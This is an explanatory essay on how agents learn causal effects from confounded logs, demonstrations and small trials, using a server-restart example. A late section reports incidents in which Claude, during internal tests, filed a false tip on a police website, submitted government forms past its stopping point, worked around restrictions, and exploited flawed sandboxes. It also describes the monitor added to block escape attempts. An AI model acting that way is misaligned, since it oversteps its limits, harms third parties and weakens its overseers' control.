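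The records discussed so far come from people doing a task, but people also write about experiments. If an engineer reports that she flipped a coin to decide whether to restart after each of 10,000 faults, and that restarts raised recovery by 12.5 points, a model can learn the effect of restarting from her report. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the text used to train language models contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences.

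Lampinen, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." They tested whether a network could learn to experiment by imitating an expert that did. Each task had five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would most increase a target variable.

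In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main way to change E, so the network had to run its own experiments and use the results instead of relying on a memorised graph. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than simple rules did, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment only on those, even in combinations it had never seen.

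Explanations also helped. In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one hidden feature determined which object earned a reward. The researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples in which only two of the features ever mattered. It could solve a new case that depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. In a related test, every training example was ambiguous because the rewarded object was unusual in all three features. Networks that had learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and likewise for colour.

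These results refute the claim that passive training can never teach anything about interventions. They don't show that the server agent could learn from its log, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks had learned how to experiment and still needed to experiment. In a follow-up test, watching the variables without intervening was not enough. Their expert also had no private information, since she experimented by a fixed routine and based her later choices only on results that the network could see too. Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding is still a problem for passive learners, and they expect agents that also train by acting to be more reliable.

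Ordinary text mixes experimental and observational evidence. One page might report a trial of restarts, while a hundred forum posts describe restarts that failed, because people post when something has gone badly wrong. A model that learned only how often "restart" and "recovered" appear together would probably underestimate what restarts do. To do better, it has to give the trial more weight than the posts.

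### Can language-model agents use causal information?

Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that language models do very well on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagree about whether this is real causal reasoning. A model that has read that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about it from memory. A more informative test is whether an agent can predict what its actions will do in a system with several interacting parts.

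In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) study language-model agents that work with several connected tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. They prove that, with hidden confounding, a model can predict past sequences perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of actions. When they increased the strength of the confounding from zero to one in a simulation, the sequence model's average squared error on interventions rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. The gap narrowed by nearly half when the recorded actions revealed more about the hidden factor.

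They also tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on τ-bench, where agents use tools to handle customer requests. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Help given to the agent | ALFWorld | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Model of past sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
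| Song and Cai's full method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

The full method learns which parts of a system affect which by looking for consistent responses to repeated actions. It can also check an action's prerequisites before the agent acts and compare the result with its prediction afterwards. It did best on all three sets of tasks, but these extra checks may explain much of the gain. An agent given the true causal structure solved only one more of ALFWorld's 134 tasks than an agent with no world model. In a separate test where the agent had the true structure throughout, highlighting the current goal raised its success rate from 45% to 75%.

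The simulation is better evidence about confounding than the benchmarks are, because Song and Cai controlled the hidden factor in it. In the benchmarks they compared whole methods, and they advise treating most of the results as diagnostic comparisons instead of precise rankings.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have a causal model to act well in many changed conditions. Their proof covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a bet, but they expect the result to extend to other decisions.

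They assume that the agent knows how conditions have changed but can't see everything that matters to its payoff. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention sets or alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. If the agent makes the best choice under every such change, someone who knows its payoffs can reconstruct, from its choices alone, the causal graph and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. This works in all environments except a set of zero volume, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

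A bet on a server shows how choices can reveal probabilities. The agent wins if it correctly predicts whether the server will recover. Suppose that, with probability r, someone makes sure that the server recovers. Otherwise, they give it a severe fault and leave it alone, in which case it recovers 30% of the time. The overall probability of recovery is r + 0.3(1 − r), which reaches one half when r is 2/7, or about 29%. A perfect agent bets against recovery below that point and on recovery above it. Someone who didn't know the 30% figure could work it out from where the agent switches:

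(0.5 − 2/7) / (1 − 2/7) = 0.3

An imperfect agent reveals an approximate model. If it switched at r = 25%, its worst bets would be 5 percentage points less likely to win than the best ones, and the same calculation would give 33% instead of 30%. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model of all the relevant variables can choose well under any of these changes and for any payoff that depends on those variables.

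The theorem doesn't show how an agent could get such a model, because it assumes an agent that already copes with the changes. But it implies that if the training data can't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all the changes.

Richens and Everitt's main example is a classifier that has learned how often features and labels occur together, but not which causes which. Suppose it predicts infection from fever. If infections cause fevers, a drug that lowers everyone's temperature makes fever a poor guide to who is infected, but doesn't change how many people are. If fevers made people vulnerable to infection, the drug would also reduce infections. To work after everyone takes the drug, the classifier must distinguish these two cases, but records from before the drug may fit both. Training on many environments encourages an agent to learn causal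 relationships, but the data must still contain enough information to identify them.

### Imagining the future and then acting

Some recent robot systems first predict a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then choose an action consistent with it, instead of copying actions directly. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that, with perfect training on the same demonstrations, these systems learn the same policy as direct copying.

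The reason is in the operators' log, which shows that they restarted 43% of the servers that recovered and 65% of those that didn't. An agent of this kind predicts recovery 68.5% of the time, then restarts servers at the operators' rate for the outcome it predicted. Overall, it restarts 0.685 × 43% + 0.315 × 65% = 50% of servers, the same share as the operators.

Its owners might try to improve on this with goal conditioning, which means having it always assume the server will recover and then do what usually accompanies a recovery. It would then restart only 43% of servers, and fewer would recover. Ortega and colleagues warn against this method when the records leave out something the people in them knew.

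Yu acknowledges that predicting the future can still be useful in practice, because it lets a robot learn from far more video. But to improve on the demonstrator, an agent has to compare what would follow from each action. Yu proves that demonstrations may not contain enough information for this, either because nobody took one of the actions or because the demonstrator used information missing from the records. The server agent has the second problem, so comparing predictions based on the operators' log would again lead it to stop restarting servers.

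Yu also gives an example of how much a single trial can help. Suppose a familiar repair always restores half of a server's capacity, and an untried repair restores either all of it or none. An agent with only past records can choose between the repairs at random, which limits its average loss to a quarter of the server's capacity compared with the better repair. It can't guarantee a smaller loss. An agent that copies the operators never tries the new repair, so it loses half the capacity if that repair works. One trial would show which repair is better.

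### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Despite these limits, agents have learned complicated skills from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings that include the screen and the players' mouse and keyboard inputs. Dreamer 4 first learned a world model, which predicts what the screen will show after each input. It then copied the players and improved by practising inside the world model, without playing the real game during training.

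The agent had an hour in each of 1,000 new game worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found a diamond in 0.7%, and no earlier agent trained only on recordings had found one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 inputs, to find a diamond. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human data, but it practised in the real game for up to 100 million steps.

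The success rates show that the world model had learned something about the effects of actions. The agent succeeded more often after practising inside the model than after copying alone, which would be unlikely if the model's predictions were badly confounded. A person also attempted 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model the researchers tested.

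Minecraft recordings have several advantages over the server log. The players acted mainly on what they saw on the screen, which is also the model's input. A player may have a secret plan, but it isn't a confounder for what happens next, because the game responds only to her inputs. Many facts are hidden from the model, such as which blocks of stone have ore behind them. These make its predictions uncertain but don't bias them, as long as the players couldn't see the ore either.

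The players' behaviour also varied widely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, attributes Dreamer 4's success partly to a powerful model and partly to a large and diverse enough dataset. At 20 frames a second, even a short recording contains many small variations in how people move, dig and build, so the data often include examples of what happens when someone acts slightly differently.

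Hafner and colleagues also hid the agent's current task from the part of the model that predicts the next frame, because it might otherwise have learned that diamonds tend to appear when someone is looking for them. They trained those predictions on ordinary stretches of play. Half of the data for learning to act came from stretches where the player completed a task, and a world model trained on these would have predicted success too often.

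Some confounding probably remains. Dreamer 4's world model takes only the last 9.6 seconds as input, but players remember more. Suppose a player sees a cave, walks around a hill, and a minute later digs straight towards it. In the recordings, people who dig at such spots often find caves, so the model will overestimate the agent's chance of finding a cave by digging at a similar spot without having seen one.

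An earlier model, Oasis, had a different problem. After a person placed a few blocks, it generated large structures that nobody had built. It may have treated the blocks as evidence of what the builder planned to do next, much as the model in the box game treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize was.

Most videos come without a record of the actions, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many action labels the world model needs. They trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied labels for only 100. On two measures of image accuracy, the model gained 85% and 100% of the improvement that labels for every hour would have brought. In another test, they supplied labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the model gained about 80% of the possible improvement in two other regions that look very different.

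They suggest that future models could learn this way from videos on the web. That would give an agent far more examples but less of the protection that the Minecraft recordings provide, because a camera often misses what the people in a video can see, hear or remember. With a few labels, a model trained on videos of server operators could learn to recognise a restart, but the video might not show that an operator restarted the server because she heard a fan failing.

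## How much experimenting is needed, and can it be made safe?

A few hundred coin flips would tell the server agent more about restarts than the operators' log ever could. The number of randomised cases that it needs for each action is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the recovery rates with and without a restart. If the owners accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, z₁ is 1.96. If they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. With recovery rates of 72.5% and 60%, n is about 220.

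Suppose a coin flip decides how to handle a random 2% of faults and the operators handle the rest. The agent then needs about 22,000 faults to get its 440 randomised cases. On average, 66.25% of the randomised servers recover, compared with 68.5% under the operators, so the whole trial results in about ten fewer recoveries. If the agent then restarts every server, its recovery rate is 4 points higher than the operators' was, which makes up the loss within 250 faults.

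An agent that has already stopped restarting servers, as in the self-confirming trap, needs an even smaller experiment. It has plenty of data on leaving servers alone, so it needs only about 100 random restarts across some 5,000 faults, or 2%. Those restarts also fix about a dozen servers that would otherwise have stayed down.

Small effects and rare harms take far more cases.

| What the trial has to detect | Cases per action | Faults needed at 2% |
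|---|---|---|
| Recovery rises from 60% to 72.5% | 220 | 22,000 |
| Recovery rises from 60% to 62.5% | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Recovery rises from 60% to 61% | 37,500 | 3.75 million |
| Wiped disks rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 2.35 million |

If restarts wipe a disk once in a thousand times, 220 restarts will wipe no disks about 80% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n restarts without an accident, the agent can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below 3/n, which here is 1.4%. So a trial can be big enough to show that restarts help but much too small to show that they are safe. The operators' log is more useful for judging safety. If only a restart can wipe a disk, the agent can simply count the accidents in the log, at least for the kinds of fault that operators treat with a restart.

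### Designs for a cautious agent

The owners may not want to randomise the response to every fault. They could randomise only when the operators have no preference between restarting a server and leaving it alone, a state doctors call equipoise. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) point out in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* that medical records may already contain such cases, because when no evidence favours either treatment, the choice may depend only on which doctor is on duty.

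This design identifies the average effect among the cases where people are undecided. If 60% of those faults are severe, the agent will find an effect of 14 points, not 12.5. The operators don't expect the trial to make outcomes worse, but it can't correct a belief that they hold firmly. An agent that is sure restarts do harm would never choose between restarting and not restarting at random. It could do better by treating the two options as equal whenever its range of possible effects includes zero. The range computed from a log without assumptions always does.

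The agent can also randomise near a decision threshold. Suppose it scores each fault from 0 to 100 and restarts the server if the score is above 60. It could flip a coin for scores between 55 and 65, where its rule implies that the choice matters least. This identifies the average effect within that band, and the agent can compare restarted and unrestarted cases directly instead of fitting lines on each side of a cutoff. If restarts prove worthwhile throughout the band, the agent can lower its threshold to 55 and randomise the next few points down. Each step stays close to cases it has already tested, which gives some protection, but not against an abrupt change, such as an old type of server that scores 54 and loses its data when restarted.

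The agent can also randomise its recommendations and let a person refuse them. This identifies the effect of recommending a restart and, under the conditions for a valid instrument, the effect of restarting the servers for which people follow the advice, but not the effect across all servers. In 1994, Balke and Pearl worked out the tightest possible bounds for such trials, according to Zhang and Bareinboim's *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* (2020).

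In the earlier example, operators approved every restart the agent proposed for a severe fault and cancelled half of those it proposed for mild faults. When the agent proposed a restart, 48.75% of servers were restarted and recovered, and operators cancelled the restart for another 25%. Restarting every server would therefore give a recovery rate between 48.75% and 73.75%. Restarting none gives 60%, which the agent observes when it proposes nothing. Restarting every server instead of none would change the recovery rate by between −11.25 and +13.75 percentage points, or between +11.25 and +13.75 if restarts never stop a server from recovering.

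Letting an operator refuse a restart makes the trial safer because she can stop one she knows to be dangerous. But the agent then learns nothing about restarts on the servers she protects. That is fine if her reasons are good and the agent will always need her approval. If the owners later stop requiring her approval, the agent will decide whether to restart those servers without having tested what happens.

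### Correcting a large log with a small trial

A trial of a few hundred faults gives a decent estimate of the average effect of a restart, but not of its effect on each kind of server. The log covers many more kinds of server, but it is biased. Kallus and colleagues use the trial to estimate that bias, then estimate the effect on each kind of server from the corrected log, an approach they call experimental grounding.

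They first fit a model to the log to get the apparent effect, ω(x), for cases with recorded features x. The correction they need is Δ(x), the same gap between the true effect and ω(x) that came up in validating a log against a trial. To estimate it from a coin-flip trial, the agent scores each recovery after a restart as +2, each recovery without a restart as −2 and each failure as 0. The average score is 0.125, the true effect. A single score is a very noisy estimate, but an unbiased one for servers of that kind. The agent then chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

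Σᵢ (scoreᵢ − ω(xᵢ) − θ·xᵢ)²

and adds θ·x to the apparent effect wherever it has log data.

Suppose the owners allow coin flips only on servers up to three years old. For one-year-old servers, the effect is −15 points when estimated from the log and +10 in the trial, so the correction is 25. For three-year-old servers, the figures are −19 and +12, so the correction is 31. If the correction keeps growing by 3 points a year, it will be 40 for six-year-old servers. If the log estimate for those servers is −24, the corrected estimate is +16.

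Kallus and colleagues prove that such estimates converge on the true effects for every kind of case in the log, given these conditions:

- The trial gave each action a real chance in every kind of case it included, and being in the trial didn't change how cases respond.
- The log includes every kind of case that the trial does. The reverse isn't necessary.
- With enough data, the model fitted to the log finds the right ω(x).
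- The correction is linear in the recorded features, or has some other known form with a fixed number of unknowns, and the trial cases vary enough to determine them.

(There is also a technical condition that rules out too many extreme values.)

This assumes less than unconfoundedness does, since an unconfounded log is the special case where the correction is zero everywhere. But the result depends heavily on the correction being linear. If the correction stops growing at three years, the true effect on six-year-old servers is only +7 points, and no trial on newer servers could reveal the difference. The argument for the method is that the alternatives are usually worse. Someone who extrapolates the effect itself from new servers to old ones also has to guess its shape, without any data from old servers.

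The researchers tried their method on the test scores of 4,218 first-graders from a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They used between 10% and 50% of the pupils from rural and inner-city schools as the trial. To make a biased log, they took pupils from all areas but kept only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. They also hid the type of area. At every trial size, the corrected estimates predicted the effects for held-out pupils better than models that used only the trial or only the log. The result is encouraging, but the researchers created the bias with one simple rule, and operators' habits may be harder to correct for.

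### Using a log to skip some trials

An agent can also experiment as it goes, using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between actions and learns from each result. One common type calculates the highest success rate each action could plausibly have, given the results so far, and tries the action with the highest figure. An action with few trials could still plausibly have a high success rate, so the algorithm tends to try it until poor results bring that figure down.

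In *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Zhang and Bareinboim add bounds from old data to such an algorithm, including the assumption-free bounds the server agent calculated from the operators' log. The algorithm discards any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. It caps the optimistic estimate for each remaining action at that action's upper bound.

They prove how much experimenting this saves. Over T rounds, the number of times that the algorithm tries a worse action depends on that action's upper bound:

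- If it is below another action's lower bound, the algorithm never tries the worse action.
- If it is below the best action's true success rate, the number of tries is at most 4 + 4e log(log T), which hardly grows.
- If it is higher than that, the number grows in proportion to log T, as it would without the log.

In the last case, no algorithm that performs reasonably well on every problem can do fundamentally better.

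Given the operators' log, the server agent is in the last case. Leaving servers alone is the worse action, but its upper bound of 89% is well above the 72.5% that restarts achieve, so the log doesn't reduce the experimenting needed. Suppose an outage of the restart tool had also shown that at most 62% of servers recover without a restart. Over 10,000 faults, the ordinary algorithm would leave roughly 250 servers alone before it had enough evidence that restarts were better. With the tighter bound, it would leave at most about 28 alone.

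Zhang and Bareinboim simulated 5,000 rounds with two actions and three kinds of old data, each chosen to illustrate one part of the theorem. The table shows the regret, the number of successes lost compared with always choosing the better action.

| Old data | True success rates | Bounds from the old data | Regret using the bounds | Regret ignoring the old data | Regret counting the old data as own trials |
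|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded log | 66%, 36% | 3–76%, 21–51% | 0.5 | 18 | 1,500 |
| Random recommendations that people could refuse | 58%, 74% | 48–61%, 70–83% | 0 | 26 | 800 |
| Trials of a different action | 20%, 40% | 0–61% for both | 24 | 23 | 1,000 |

The last column matters most for anyone building an agent. An algorithm that treated the old records as results of its own trials chose the worse action almost every time, and 5,000 rounds of real experience didn't correct this. Ignoring the records would have been far better, and using them to set bounds was better still in the first two cases.

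With two actions, an agent can never use a confounded log to rule out either one before the first trial, because their bounds always overlap, though it sometimes can with a record of random recommendations. The simulations used 5,000 old records to calculate the bounds. With a short log, the bounds would be uncertain, so the agent should widen them to allow for sampling error. Otherwise it could discard a good action by mistake and never try it again.

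*Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds* (Gong, You and Zhang, 2023) extends the approach to agents that can see some features of each case before they choose. Even an agent that can run unlimited trials may benefit from keeping its old log. Bareinboim and colleagues found in the casino example that an agent facing hidden confounders sometimes needs both observational and experimental data to do well.

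### Simulators and other people's trials

An agent could make its mistakes in a simulator instead. But if engineers build the simulator by fitting a model to the operators' log, simulated restarts will lower recovery by 19 points, and randomizing those restarts a million times will give the same result. Engineers can avoid this by building the simulator from what they know about how servers work, but it will then include only the kinds of failure they thought of.

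A sandbox, a working copy of the system cut off from the outside world, is usually more realistic because it runs the real software. It is easy to crash a program there on purpose, but some faults are hard to reproduce, such as a disk that has been wearing out for six years. If the sandbox can produce only mild faults, the agent will find that restarts raise recovery by 5 points, which is correct for those faults but too low for the mix of faults in the real system.

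Someone else may have already run the trial. Suppose another company published a randomised trial of restarts in which 20% of the faults were severe, so the average effect was 8 points. If it reported the results separately for severe and mild faults, the agent can reweight them:

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_s P(y | do(a), s) P*(s)

The star marks the agent's own site, where half the faults are severe, so the answer is 12.5 points. For this, the agent needs to know only what share of faults are severe, not which ones, and the operators could probably estimate that share.

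Carrying a result over in this way is called transport. It assumes that, at both companies, "restart" means the same thing and severe faults respond to restarts in the same way. It also requires the trial to include every kind of case that matters. Kallus and colleagues give the example of a Californian health organisation that must rely on a small Swiss trial from several years ago. If the trial left out some kinds of patient, reweighting can't add them, so their method extrapolates the bias instead.

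A trial of the wrong action helps even less. Suppose the published trial forced restarts, but the agent can only recommend them, and operators follow or ignore its advice for hidden reasons (the last row of the table above). Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the bounds are then the same whether or not the agent recommends a restart, so the bounds alone can't show which is better.

### When a test reaches the real world

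In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations after finding that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes a test on 18 July in which a version of Claude had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form on it to say it might have information about a case.

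The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. In another incident, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It called the overall impact minimal (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

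These tests carried the same kind of risk as trials of what an action does, although they had a different purpose. Choosing webpages at random meant the model would eventually act on one where no sensible person would have wanted a test. A cautious experimenter lists the acceptable actions first and randomises only among them. The delay also matters, because owners can't stop a trial early if nobody notices the harm for nearly three months.

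Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several sandboxes that the company had set up wrongly and whose flaws its models used, although none of these cases led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The company added a program that watches for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Cutting off the live web is a stricter measure, and it was probably the right decision while the company worked out what had gone wrong. But it also makes the tests less like real use, so their results are harder to apply there.

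### The cost of not experimenting

An agent can do harm even if it never experiments. If the server agent trusts the log and stops restarting servers, 125 of every 1,000 servers that fail will stay down when a restart policy would have saved them. Nobody will blame the agent for these failures because each one looks like an ordinary fault, whereas everyone will know who is responsible if a coin flip in an experiment leaves a server down.

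The women who got hormones in the Women's Health Initiative trial took a risk. But without the trial, doctors could have kept giving the same treatment to far more women, believing it was good for their hearts.

A trial can be worth running even when the repair it tests probably doesn't work, though the case against experimenting is strongest when one failure can't be undone. Suppose the owners are considering an untried repair. They think there is a 10% chance that it raises the recovery rate from 60% to 72.5% and a 90% chance that it lowers it to 50%. A trial would use the repair on 220 servers and lose about 17 recoveries on average. If the repair works, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting that, and the agent would then gain 1,250 recoveries over the next 10,000 faults. The expected gain is about 100 recoveries, which is more than the 17 lost in the trial, so the trial is worth running.

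If the repair also has a 1% chance of destroying customer records the first time anyone uses it, the trial is still worth running as long as losing the records is no worse than about 8,000 failed recoveries. A company that hosts hobby websites might accept that risk, but a bank shouldn't. Many people would reject the idea of weighing some losses, such as a patient's death, against a number of smaller gains.

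Much of the disagreement is over that 1%. The agent can't learn it from a small trial, just as 220 restarts are too few to show a one-in-a-thousand harm, and an estimate from its log may be confounded. Someone who trusts the estimate will see refusing the trial as harmful and unfounded, while someone who doesn't will see the trial as gambling with other people's records. I'd refuse the trial if a single try could do irreparable damage and nobody can explain why it wouldn't.

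 Refusal is harder to defend for restarts, which operators already perform hundreds of times in every thousand faults.

Owners can sometimes make a dangerous action safe enough to try. If they copy a disk before the agent reinstalls the system, a failed repair wastes an hour but loses no data. They can also let the agent try the action on one server that nobody depends on, then wait long enough for slow damage to appear before allowing it on ten. No such precaution exists for sending a message to the police or giving a dose of a drug, because nobody can undo either one.
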